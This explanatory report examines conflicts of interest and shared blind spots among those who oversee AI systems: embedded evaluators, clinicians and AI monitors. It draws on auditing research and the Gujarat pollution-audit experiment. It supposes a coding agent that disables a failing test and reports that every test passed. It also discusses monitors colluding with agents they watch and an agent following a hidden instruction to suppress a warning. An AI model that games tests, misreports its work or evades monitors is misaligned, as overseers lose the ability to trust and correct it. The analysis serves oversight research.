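# Conflicts of interest in the oversight of AI: evaluators, clinicians and AI monitors that share the deployer's interests

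## What does it mean for an overseer to share the deployer's interests?

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking an AI system for faults and reporting or blocking them. The overseer is the person, organisation or AI system that does the checking. The deployer is the party that uses the AI system and gains from its use, and often it also developed the system. An overseer usually needs to work closely with the deployer, because the deployer has the system, its logs and the staff who understand it. That closeness can give the overseer a stake in finding no faults, or leave it with the same blind spots as the system it checks. These problems arise for outside organisations that test AI companies' models, clinicians who supervise AI tools, and AI models that monitor other AI models.

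### Three cases

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. METR disclosed in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it relies on strong working relationships with these companies and that this affected the assessment. Any company could withdraw without a public announcement. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it judged neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, but it does use free access and computing credit from them, and it could lose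 that access if it fell out with a company.

Accenture, a consulting firm, has a more familiar, financial stake. In September 2026 Anthropic named it as an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation whose staff work inside the AI company with access to internal systems. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, and that it said in its announcement that pooled or government money would be better.

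In a hypothetical clinic, a radiologist earns an extra fee for every scan that an AI tool reads first, provided the radiologist signs off on the tool's reading. Rejecting a reading takes time and forfeits the fee, and a run of rejections might lead the clinic to drop the tool. Even a careful, honest radiologist, who is the person best placed to notice that the tool is failing, therefore earns more while the failure goes unnoticed.

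AI companies use agents in their own research and also run the systems that monitor those agents. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the exercise uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The exercise could not show that these arose because Anthropic was responsible for both the agents and the monitoring, since any new security system might have vulnerabilities.

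A monitor is an AI model that reads another AI system's actions or outputs and flags suspect ones. A trusted monitor is one, usually a weaker model, that its developer believes will report honestly; "trusted" does not imply that it is independent of the developer. A judge model scores the outputs of AI models, for instance on quality. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share training data, methods or ancestry.

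An overseer's performance can be measured by its miss rate, the share of real faults it fails to flag, and its false alarm rate, the share of sound cases it wrongly flags. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 50 of them harmful, and a monitor flags 40 of the harmful actions and 19 of the 950 harmless ones. Its miss rate is 20% and its false alarm rate is 2%. Either rate alone can mislead, because a monitor that flags everything has a miss rate of zero but is useless. For this reason, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), who propose a protocol for auditing AI agents in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, want auditors to report detection and false alarms together.

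### Incentive conflicts and shared flaws

An overseer has a conflict of interest when it stands to gain or lose by what its check finds. Medicine uses a broader definition. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter written for American medicine, distinguishes a primary interest, such as the patient's welfare or the integrity of research, from a secondary one, such as income or promotion. Under its definition, a conflict exists when circumstances create a risk that the secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgement about the primary one. Most secondary interests, such as a doctor's interest in earning a living, are legitimate.

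An overseer has an incentive conflict when it could find a fault but benefits from not finding or not reporting it. An evaluator, for example, might leave out a test that might expose the fault, interpret an ambiguous result favorably, or find the fault and omit it from the published report. It could do either of the first two without realizing that the incentive had influenced it.

When an overseer shares a flaw with the system it oversees, it would report the fault but cannot detect it. If an agent fails to recognise that a certain command is dangerous, a monitor trained on the same data may fail to recognise it too. Changing the overseer's pay or contract will not help, because even an honest monitor with the agent's blind spot will approve the command every time.

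People often use the word "independence" both for who controls an auditor and for which technical components the auditor shares with the system under audit, which leads to remedies for the wrong problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade audits on these separately. They also grade whether anyone could have altered the evidence, since an honest and able auditor can still go wrong on doctored records. In their model, a fault comes to light only if the auditor both catches and reports it, so weakness at either stage reduces the share of faults found. One of their examples is an invoice-checking agent that follows a hidden instruction to suppress a warning. An outside firm using an AI auditor from the agent's own model family catches and reports 8.9% of such faults after the agent has missed them. An in-house team with unrelated tools and tamper-proof records catches and reports 51.6%, even though it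 is closer to the deployer.

Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the inputs to this calculation, including a 60% chance that an in-house team reports what it catches. The percentages therefore illustrate how one problem can occur without the other, but they don't show how large either is in practice.

Poor incentives and technical flaws can also occur together. A company may pick a monitor from its own model family because that model is cheap and readily available, so a commercial interest leads to a technical blind spot. One way to separate the two causes is to consider which faults the overseer would still miss if it received a large reward for every true fault it reported. Those misses point to a technical flaw, while any that the reward would eliminate point to incentives.

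### In what sense a monitor has interests

Taken literally, the definition of a conflict of interest hardly applies to a monitor model. The model has no salary or shares, cannot take a job at the company whose agents it watches, and will not lose a contract over an unwelcome finding.

When the overseer is an AI monitor, the interests at stake are those of the people who set it up. A developer chooses which model will serve as monitor, writes its instructions, and decides which actions it will see, how suspicious an action must look before it is flagged, and who reads the flags. Every false alarm takes up staff time or halts an agent in the middle of useful work. A developer in a hurry therefore has a reason to set the threshold high, which lets more faults through. Charnock and colleagues list much the same points for outside evaluators to examine in a company's monitoring: whether monitors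 cover the agent activity that matters, whether they reliably flag harm, and whether staff escalate and review the flags. A developer can go wrong on any of these even when the monitor works as intended.

A developer can also influence a monitor through training. If it trains both the monitor and the agent, the monitor may approve the agent's conduct because both learned the same standard of what is normal. Judge models show a similar bias called self-preference, a tendency to rate their own outputs higher than the quality warrants. Either effect can produce errors that favour the developer, even if the model has no goal of benefiting it.

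A monitor might also cooperate with the agent it watches, particularly if both are copies of one model. Researchers call this collusion, and Ghanem and Al-Bander cite earlier work in which monitoring by the same model got worse under it. A colluding monitor would not serve the developer's interests, since the developer wants to know if its agents are misbehaving. So "the monitor shares the developer's interests" is shorthand for a claim about the developer's choices or about inherited errors, and it is best to say which.

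### Ties on human overseers

Human overseers can be tied to a deployer through money, careers and friendships, and fees are the most obvious tie. AI companies currently choose and pay for their own evaluations. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a company's freedom to shop around gives evaluators a reason to be lenient to win repeat business. An evaluator's other business with the company may be worth more than the fee. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic has announced a joint business group with the firm and training on its Claude models for about 30,000 Accenture staff.

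On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations that test AI systems, published an open letter on embedded evaluation. One of the terms in the Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture's arrangement seems hard to reconcile with that condition.

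Grants tie an overseer less directly. A charity can refuse all company money and still depend on a donor who holds shares in an AI company. Bak-Coleman (2026), a sharp critic of the Forum, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the Forum's members have close ties to the AI industry through shared funders and through staff who move between the two. METR turns down donations from employees of the leading AI companies, but this cannot rule out every indirect financial tie.

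Equity ties can bias an evaluator against a deployer as well as in its favour, for example when the deployer's competitor owns part of the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI research company, in April 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, raises the case as a gap in the Forum's independence standard, but acknowledges that it is not clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If a tie to a competitor did bias an assessment, it would more likely lead to too many alarms than too few.

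Future employment matters because evaluators and AI companies recruit from the same small pool. Bak-Coleman points to an assessment of Anthropic during which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. The evaluator could truthfully answer "no" to the standard's question about working for both sides at once. Past employment raises a similar worry because former colleagues may be friends, and the National Academies list favours to friends and family among secondary interests.

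The tie most particular to AI is the evaluator's dependence on the developer for access. Financial auditors usually have a legal right to see the books. AI developers decide who can examine their models and how closely, and researchers who probe those models risk losing access or facing legal threats, according to earlier work reviewed in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Even the more generous recent arrangements depend largely on the developer's goodwill. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, when "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Anthropic is now giving a METR team access like an employee's. Such access lets evaluators see far more, but it also means they lose far more if the developer withdraws it.

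Reputation is harder to classify because it can encourage or discourage criticism. An evaluator may hope to become known for catching a serious fault, or may fear becoming known as an alarmist whom companies stop inviting. Conflict-of-interest rules mostly address money rather than such motives. The National Academies give a practical reason: money is easier to measure and regulate, though not necessarily more corrupting than ambition or friendship.

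### What would show that a conflict harms detection

A conflict of interest is a feature of the overseer's circumstances, whether or not it has influenced anyone. The radiologist in the constructed example has a conflict even if every reading is correct, so pointing it out does not accuse the radiologist of wrongdoing. An overseer's sincere assurance that the money made no difference is weak evidence, because the National Academies point to research suggesting that even small gifts can sway decisions and that people may be unaware of the influence.

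Inspecting motives or individual decisions rarely resolves the matter. Outsiders cannot reliably reconstruct why someone made dozens of small judgements, many of which were close calls with good reasons on both sides. For example, the report on METR's pilot is open about the relationships involved, which shows that a conflict existed and affected the process, including some choices about what to publish. But a reader still cannot tell from the report whether a different assessor would have found or disclosed a more serious risk.

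To show that a tie to the deployer harms detection, a study needs faults that are known independently of the overseer's verdict, either because an experimenter planted them or because later events confirmed them. It also needs a comparison group of overseers without the tie, who check the same material or randomly assigned material, and a count of misses and false alarms in each group. Suppose 40 audit teams examine an AI system with 20 planted faults. The study randomly assigns each team to be paid either by the deployer, with the prospect of further work, or by a common fund. If the deployer's teams report 11 faults on average and the others report 15, with similar false alarm rates and a gap too large to attribute to chance, the tie has harmed detection. The teams' private notes would then show whether they had failed to find the missing faults or had found them and not reported them.

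A test for a shared flaw compares two monitors, one from the agent's model family and one from outside it, on the same planted misbehaviour. The monitors must be about equally capable, because a strong monitor from the agent's family may well catch more than a weak one from outside it, and the result would then reveal little about the effect of sharing a model family.

Studies of this kind are rare for AI evaluators because nobody has a full list of the real faults in a frontier model, so nobody can count what an evaluator missed. Companies also choose their evaluators, which rules out random assignment. They can influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public material seldom shows whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

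Existing evaluators are also hard to compare because those with the closest ties to the deployer often have the best access. An embedded evaluator who holds back a few findings may still report more faults than a fully independent one who can only query the public product. A raw comparison would then make the conflict of interest look beneficial.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest gathering better evidence through proficiency tests for evaluators and, where feasible, by slipping simulated cases into routine work so that evaluators do not know which cases are tests. Since the faults in the simulated cases would be known, researchers could count how many of them evaluators miss under ordinary working conditions. To show the effect of a conflict of interest, researchers would have to give the same hidden cases to evaluators without that conflict. The institutions to accredit or certify AI evaluators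 also do not yet exist.

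## How does a shared interest or a shared flaw become a missed fault?

Correcting a fault in an AI system takes five steps. A check has to cover the fault, the overseer has to notice it and judge it serious, someone has to report it, and a person with authority has to act on the report. Conflicts of interest and shared flaws tend to interfere with different steps.

### One fault, five stages

A hypothetical coding agent sometimes disables a test its code has failed, then reports that every test passed. Its developer wants to release it in three weeks. The developer has hired an outside evaluator and runs its own monitor, which reads the agent's actions.

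The evaluator's contract might cover whether the model helps with cyberattacks and weapons but not whether it is honest in routine programming, and then nobody looks for the fault. Kalkar and colleagues observe that the leading AI companies largely control what evaluators assess. They also cite reports of companies withholding details of their models and demanding results in very little time. An evaluator hoping for more work has a reason to accept such terms. The developer makes a similar choice if it sets its monitor to check commands that reach the internet but ignore edits to test files.

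Even when the fault is in scope, the overseer may miss it, and shared flaws do most of their harm at this stage. A monitor from the agent's model family may read the command that disables the test and approve it as routine, because both models learned from code in which programmers often do this. Doctored records, such as a log with the command deleted, can also hide the fault.

An evaluator who notices the disabled test must still decide whether it is a sign of deception or a clumsy way of dealing with a test that often fails for no good reason. The evidence fits both readings, so a stake in the answer can easily influence the verdict. With a monitor, the developer makes the equivalent decision when choosing the threshold.

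An evaluator who considers the fault serious can still describe it vaguely, mention it only in private, or give way when the company asks for a redaction. Dependence on the company's goodwill matters most at this stage. Evaluators also have to choose when to contest a redaction, and METR sets a fairly high bar for doing so.

A full and frank report can also achieve nothing if the people who receive it have a conflict of interest. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001, had an internal Professional Standards Group whose job was to hold its auditors to the highest standards. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) reports that the firm's top management overruled the group's recommendations on Enron. The group answered to managers whose firm earned fees from Enron.

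Losses at the five stages compound. If each stage passes on 90% of the faults that reach it, only 59% are corrected (0.9^5). If the check covers only half of the faults, improving the later stages cannot raise the share corrected above 50%. An overruled recommendation leaves memos behind, but a fault that nobody tested for leaves no trace in the overseer's files, so investigations after a scandal probably understate how many faults were missed at the start.

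### How a stake changes what an overseer believes

Moore, Tetlock and their co-authors call the gradual corruption of well-meaning professionals "moral seduction". Their article sets out a theory and reviews earlier research, but reports no new experiment. They argue that most auditors who go easy on a client never decide to do so. People accept evidence for a convenient conclusion fairly readily and look for flaws in evidence against it, without noticing that they treat the two differently. Auditors also have to justify their work every day to clients and superiors whose wishes they know, which encourages them to find reasons to go along with those wishes.

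Small lapses can then grow. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues give the example of an auditor who allows an accounting practice at the edge of the rules. The next year the client goes slightly past the edge, and objecting would cast doubt on the earlier approval. In the third year the auditor endorses a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and client are actively covering up what they have done. The researchers offer this as a partial explanation of how Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts. The hypothesis is plausible, and it could apply equally to an evaluator who assesses successive versions of a model.

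Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested this more directly in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. They gave 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms five short cases in which the accounting rules did not settle the answer. Half read that the company in the case had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Nine later withdrew their answers. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. If the role made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time.

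Eight percentage points is a modest effect, but the manipulation was also weak. The auditors were reading about imaginary clients and had no fees at stake. They also had reasons to be on guard, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently moved from Arthur Andersen after its conviction. The experiment shows that the client's identity changed the verdict on the same accounts, which is a failure at the stage of judging seriousness. It cannot show which group was right, because the cases had no agreed answers.

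The auditors' own valuations leaned in the same direction, though not by a statistically significant amount. Half of the participants gave their own valuation before they saw the company's figure, which made no detectable difference to how often they approved the company's figure. This result counts slightly against one part of the earlier theory, that people are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves.

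In their second experiment, Moore and colleagues put 112 students and members of the public in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent advising each. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. The agents first advised their clients openly, then gave the experimenters a private valuation, which they were told to make as impartial as possible. A panel of eight professors had valued the company at $14 million, and any agent whose private figure came within $3 million of that earned an extra $3. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

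The agents knew their role had affected them, but they underestimated how much. On average, sellers' agents thought it had raised their figure by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Those estimates account for $1 million of a $7.8 million gap. Agents could also bet on their own accuracy, but the accurate ones were no more likely to do so.

Some agents received a fixed fee, some shared in their client's gains, and some could win future business from the client. The pay scheme made no significant difference to the private valuations. But the 56 agents were split across six combinations of role and pay, so each group had only about nine people, too few to rule out a moderate effect of pay. A third experiment of the same size paid every agent a fixed fee and varied how well the agent knew the client. The gap between the two sides was again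 large ($16.5 million against $11.3 million). Agents who never met their clients seemed less biased, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Research on lawsuits supports the same conclusion. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed a series of experiments and concluded that self-serving judgement comes from evaluating information selectively. In the basic design, two people read 27 pages about a motorcyclist who was injured in a road accident and sued a driver for $100,000. Each then predicted what a judge who had read the same pages had awarded. People playing the motorcyclist predicted almost twice as much as people playing the driver.

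Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, ran the case with 98 business students, who earned money or course credit for accurately predicting the judge's award, which was $30,560. The two sides' predictions differed by $21,783 on average. Among students who first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the difference was $4,676, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The students already had the contrary evidence, and it affected their predictions once the task made them pay attention to it. In the same researchers' earlier work, telling people about the bias had not helped. People expected their opponents to show it but believed they were immune themselves.

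Babcock and colleagues describe an older study that is closer to an overseer's work because participants had to count faults. Students at Princeton and Dartmouth watched a rough football game between the two universities and recorded the rule violations. Students at each university recorded fewer violations by their own team than students at the other university did, though loyalty was their only stake and no money was involved.

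Such effects also appear quickly. Spamann (2024) randomly assigned law students to one side of a mock Supreme Court case. After 40 minutes or less, over half of those representing the petitioner (the side that brought the appeal) predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those on the other side. An evaluator who works inside an AI company for months has far longer to absorb its point of view, but may be partly protected because an evaluator's job is to judge the company rather than argue for it.

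### Do overseers bias their reports on purpose?

A simpler explanation is that overseers know the truth and slant their reports because they benefit from doing so. Economic models of auditing have mostly assumed this. In them, the auditor either audits honestly or colludes with the client. If this were the full explanation, people would stop slanting their answers once they could answer privately and benefit from being accurate.

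The agents in the 2010 experiments had that opportunity and remained biased. A payment of $3 may be too little to bring out someone's real opinion, but the bias also persisted when Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, offered a substantial payment for accuracy. Their participants predicted a court's ruling after they had stopped acting as defence counsel or prosecutor. Spamann therefore prefers "role-induced bias" to "self-serving bias", since people who have left a role no longer have a motive to distort.

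The timing of the role also matters, which suggests that people are not only pretending. In his lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), the economist David Autor describes the design that Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) used in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*. Some participants learned their side before reading the accident case. Others learned it just before the negotiation, after they had read the case and made their predictions. Both groups had the same reason to drive a hard bargain, but those who learned their side before reading more often failed to settle.

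Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this experiment and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. Their Bayesian analysis weighed the original result against the possibility of no effect and moved most of the weight to no effect. They attribute this to the smaller size of the effect in their laboratory and count the replication as a success. Several independent experiments support the existence of the bias, but its size is much less certain, and the early figures may well be too high.

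The deliberate explanation still has some support. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may have kept their private figures close to their public ones to look consistent. None of their participants risked a fine or a career. Pay also affected what agents told their clients, even though it did not measurably affect their private valuations. Only 17% of agents who hoped for future business endorsed the client's figure without changes, compared with about half of the other agents. Most of the changes they proposed moved the figure further in the client's favour.

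Outright deception also happens in practice. US regulators found that Andersen had conspired with another client, Waste Management, to hide accurate accounting data from the public. In field studies, researchers can detect deliberate misreporting more directly by repeating the overseer's measurements, as they did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

The evidence fits a mixture of biased judgment and biased reporting. Affiliation biases what an overseer believes, mostly in ambiguous cases, while money and fear of losing work can also change what the overseer is willing to report. Penalties for fraud address biased reporting but do little about an overseer who sincerely thinks the verdict was fair. Investigators looking for an incriminating email will also find nothing if nobody had a corrupt intention.

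Unconscious bias also makes an incentive conflict harder to distinguish from a shared flaw. Offering a large reward for every true fault separates the two only if the overseer can still respond to the reward, and someone who has already studied the case from the deployer's side may no longer be able to. Such an overseer can miss a fault while honestly trying to find it, just as an overseer with a shared flaw would. None of these experiments tested AI evaluators, so the size of the effect in their work is unknown.

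### Why a second check may add little

Blind spots that come from shared technology can be described with some simple mathematics. Suppose checker A misses a fault with probability pA and checker B misses it with probability pB. If the misses are independent, both miss it with probability pA·pB. If the misses are correlated, the probability is:

Pr(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB))

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two checkers' misses. By definition, it is the probability that both miss minus the probability expected if their misses were independent, all divided by the product of the two standard deviations. An event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), and substituting this and rearranging gives the formula above.

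When both checkers have the same miss rate p, the formula reduces to p² + ρ·p(1−p). Suppose there are 1,000 faults and p = 0.10, so the first checker misses 100. If ρ is 0, the second checker catches 90 of those and 10 escape. If ρ is 0.5, it catches 45 and 55 escape. If ρ is 1, it catches none of them, even though its 10% miss rate looks acceptable on its own.

A related formula gives the number of independent checks that n correlated ones are worth:

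Effective number of checks = n/(1+(n−1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey sampling. Averaging n independent verdicts reduces the variance of the average by a factor of n, but a correlation of ρ between the verdicts makes that variance 1+(n−1)ρ times larger. At ρ = 0.5, three checks are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones and nine to 1.8, and the total stays below 2 however many the developer adds.

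Engineers know the underlying problem as common-cause failure. Two backup pumps offer little extra safety if both depend on the same power supply. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply a standard engineering model of such failures to AI auditors. With probability γ (gamma), a shared cause makes every checker miss the fault. Otherwise each checker misses it independently with probability q. The chance that all k checkers miss is then:

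Pr(all k miss) = γ + (1−γ)·q^k

Extra checkers shrink the second term towards zero but leave γ unchanged. The important quantity is therefore the share of a checker's misses that come from the shared cause, γ/p, which engineers call the beta factor. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume a beta factor of 0.90 for an auditor from the audited agent's own model family. They use 0.46 for a model from a different vendor, which they derive from a study in which nine AI judges' votes were equivalent to about two independent votes.

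Checkers can also miss the same faults without sharing a component, because some faults are harder to find than others and competent checkers tend to miss the same hard ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander credit a reader, Taiko Toeda, with pointing out that we cannot tell a shared cause from varying difficulty by looking at the correlation between pairs of checkers. A shared cause and varying difficulty have very different consequences for a large panel, as the table below shows for 1,000 faults and checkers that each miss 10%.

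| Number of checks | Escaped faults: independent misses | Escaped faults: varying difficulty, ρ ≈ 0.44 | Escaped faults: shared cause, ρ ≈ 0.44 | Escaped faults: shared cause, same model family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 49 | 49 | 90 |
| 3 | 1 | 32 | 46 | 90 |
| 9 | almost 0 | 9 | 46 | 90 |

The two middle columns have the same correlation and show the same number of missed faults with two checks. With nine checks, one arrangement lets through 9 faults and the other 46. A company that has compared only pairs of monitors would therefore have to test larger panels on planted faults to learn whether a third or a ninth monitor would help. The effective number of checks can also mislead. The formula treats nine checks with a correlation of 0.44 as about two independent checks, which would let through 10 faults, but the nine checks let through 46 if a shared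 cause produces the correlation.

In the shared-cause columns, adding one checker with unrelated weaknesses would help more than adding any number of copies. Completely unrelated weaknesses are an ideal, though. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's modeling, even the most diverse arrangement, which combines several vendors' models with a rule-based checker, lets through about 14 faults in 1,000 after two checks, compared with 10 if the weaknesses were completely unrelated.

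Extra checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose each monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless actions, independently of the others. If a flag from any one of them stops the agent, nine monitors will stop about 17% of harmless actions. If all nine share the agent's blind spot, a developer could accept these interruptions and still detect almost no additional faults.

### Combining the chance of catching with the chance of reporting

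Ghanem and Al-Bander combine shared flaws with incentives by multiplying the chance that an auditor catches a fault the agent has missed by the chance that the auditor reports it. They set the result to zero if the available records could not reveal the fault. Even a regulator-appointed auditor with excellent tools therefore scores zero if the deployer's staff have rewritten the log, unless the records are tamper-evident.

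The catch rate follows from the beta factor. For a same-family auditor with p = 0.10 and γ = 0.09, the agent and the auditor both miss 9.01% of faults. Since the agent misses 10%, the auditor catches only 9.9% of those. The other catch rates come from the same calculation. The table shows the results for the hidden instruction to the invoice-checking agent, assuming adequate records.

| Auditor and assumed chance of reporting | Agent's own model family (catches 9.9%) | Another vendor's model (catches 50.9%) | Several vendors' models and a rule-based checker (catches 85.9%) |
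|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team (60%) | 5.9% | 30.6% | 51.6% |
| External firm paid by the deployer (90%) | 8.9% | 45.8% | 77.3% |
| Auditor appointed by a regulator (100%) | 9.9% | 50.9% | 85.9% |

The internal team finds and reports 51.6% of faults and the external firm 8.9%, but only because the internal team has much better tools. With the same tools, the external firm finds and reports one and a half times as many faults as the internal team.

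The 51.6% also assumes a generous catch rate of 85.9%. A rule-based checker that matches invoices to orders has no particular ability to notice a hidden instruction, so for this kind of fault that rate depends entirely on the assumed diversity of the AI models. With the middle setting of 50.9%, the internal team's result falls to 30.6%. Its lead over the external firm with the same-family auditor shrinks from 42.7 percentage points to 21.7, or from nearly six times as many faults to about three and a half times. If the external firm also adopts the other vendor's model, it overtakes the internal team, with 45.8%.

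Less favourable assumptions can reverse the original ranking too. Suppose the internal team reports only 40% of what it catches, the lowest value Ghanem and Al-Bander try, and the external firm uses a different version of the agent's model, which they assume catches 29.0% of faults. The external firm then finds and reports 26.1% of the faults, and the internal team 20.4%.

These parameters are all assumed, so the calculation illustrates the mechanism but does not measure real audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a study that would plant faults and test auditors with different degrees of technical overlap.

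The model also understates the role of incentives. It assumes that a tie to the deployer changes only the chance of reporting a fault, as if everyone judged what they saw impartially and then decided whether to speak up. The experiments with auditors and agents suggest that the tie also affects judgement. If loyalty to colleagues led the internal team to dismiss some real faults as harmless, and its catch rate fell from 50.9% to 40%, it would find and report 24% of the faults rather than 30.6%. This drop could not be detected from the team's reporting records, because the team would still report the same share of the faults it recognised.

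## What happens when firms choose and pay their own auditors?

The best evidence comes from industries outside AI where researchers can compare the overseer's report with a second measurement. In Gujarat, a state in western India, economists changed how pollution auditors were assigned and paid, then sent other people to repeat the auditors' measurements. Studies of car inspections, factory audits, bond ratings and drug trials cover a wider range of industries but give weaker evidence of cause and effect.

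### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant hired and paid its own audit firm, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The auditors were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the regulator.

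The system had formal safeguards: auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for filing false reports. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), and plants paid 24,000 on average. Some auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. The regulator assumed the reports were unreliable and gave them little attention, although it punished plants when it had its own evidence. In the year before the experiment, it cut off the water or power of about one plant in ten.

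The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to hire a private auditor. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a new system and left 240 in the old one. In the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited plants of this type, repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the colleges would repeat about 20% of the readings, but not which ones.

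In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, while keeping the average at 45,000 rupees per audit. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

These back-checks covered only plants in the new system. To compare the two systems, the researchers had the same colleges back-check a sample of plants from both groups late in the second year. The auditors under the old system were not warned, and the results did not affect their pay.

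The clearest sign of false reporting was in the figures for suspended particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney gases, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, including 73% with readings between 75% and 100% of it. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. If plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, the back-checks would also have clustered just below the limit. Auditors appear to have made up figures that would pass without attracting attention. They also reported some very clean plants as just below the limit, perhaps because inventing a figure cost less than measuring one.

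The table shows the results for all the pollutants together.

| | Plant hires and pays its auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference (false reports of compliance) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Difference as a share of readings above the limit | 65% | 14% |

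The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors missed about two thirds of violations under the old system and about one in seven under the new one, according to the rough estimate in the last row. The real rates may be somewhat higher, because each wrongly reported violation cancels out a missed one in this calculation. Some false reporting continued under the new system. For particulate matter, auditors still put 39% of plants in the band just below the limit, while the back-checks put only 14% there.

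About 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison if the missing plants differed between the two groups. But filing rates were similar in both groups, and adjusting for the missing plants' characteristics barely changed the effect on reported compliance.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, an independent survey found their emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of plants in the old system. Plants differ so widely that, for one common measure of organic waste in water, a fifth of a standard deviation is more than the legal limit. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* (2018), a case study from the research network to which the economists belong, puts the reduction at 28%. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system,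 and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were real.

Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this. Closure notices and orders to cut off utilities made up over 70% of its responses when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but under 10% when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit was therefore unlikely to face these penalties even if its auditor reported honestly.

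### Which of the changes mattered?

The researchers tested the changes as a package because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. The experiment therefore shows that the package worked, but not how much random assignment, the central fund, the higher fee and the back-checks each contributed. The researchers also expected the parts to depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing figures, or pass part of the fee back to the plant. Auditors who were back-checked but not randomly assigned would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency.

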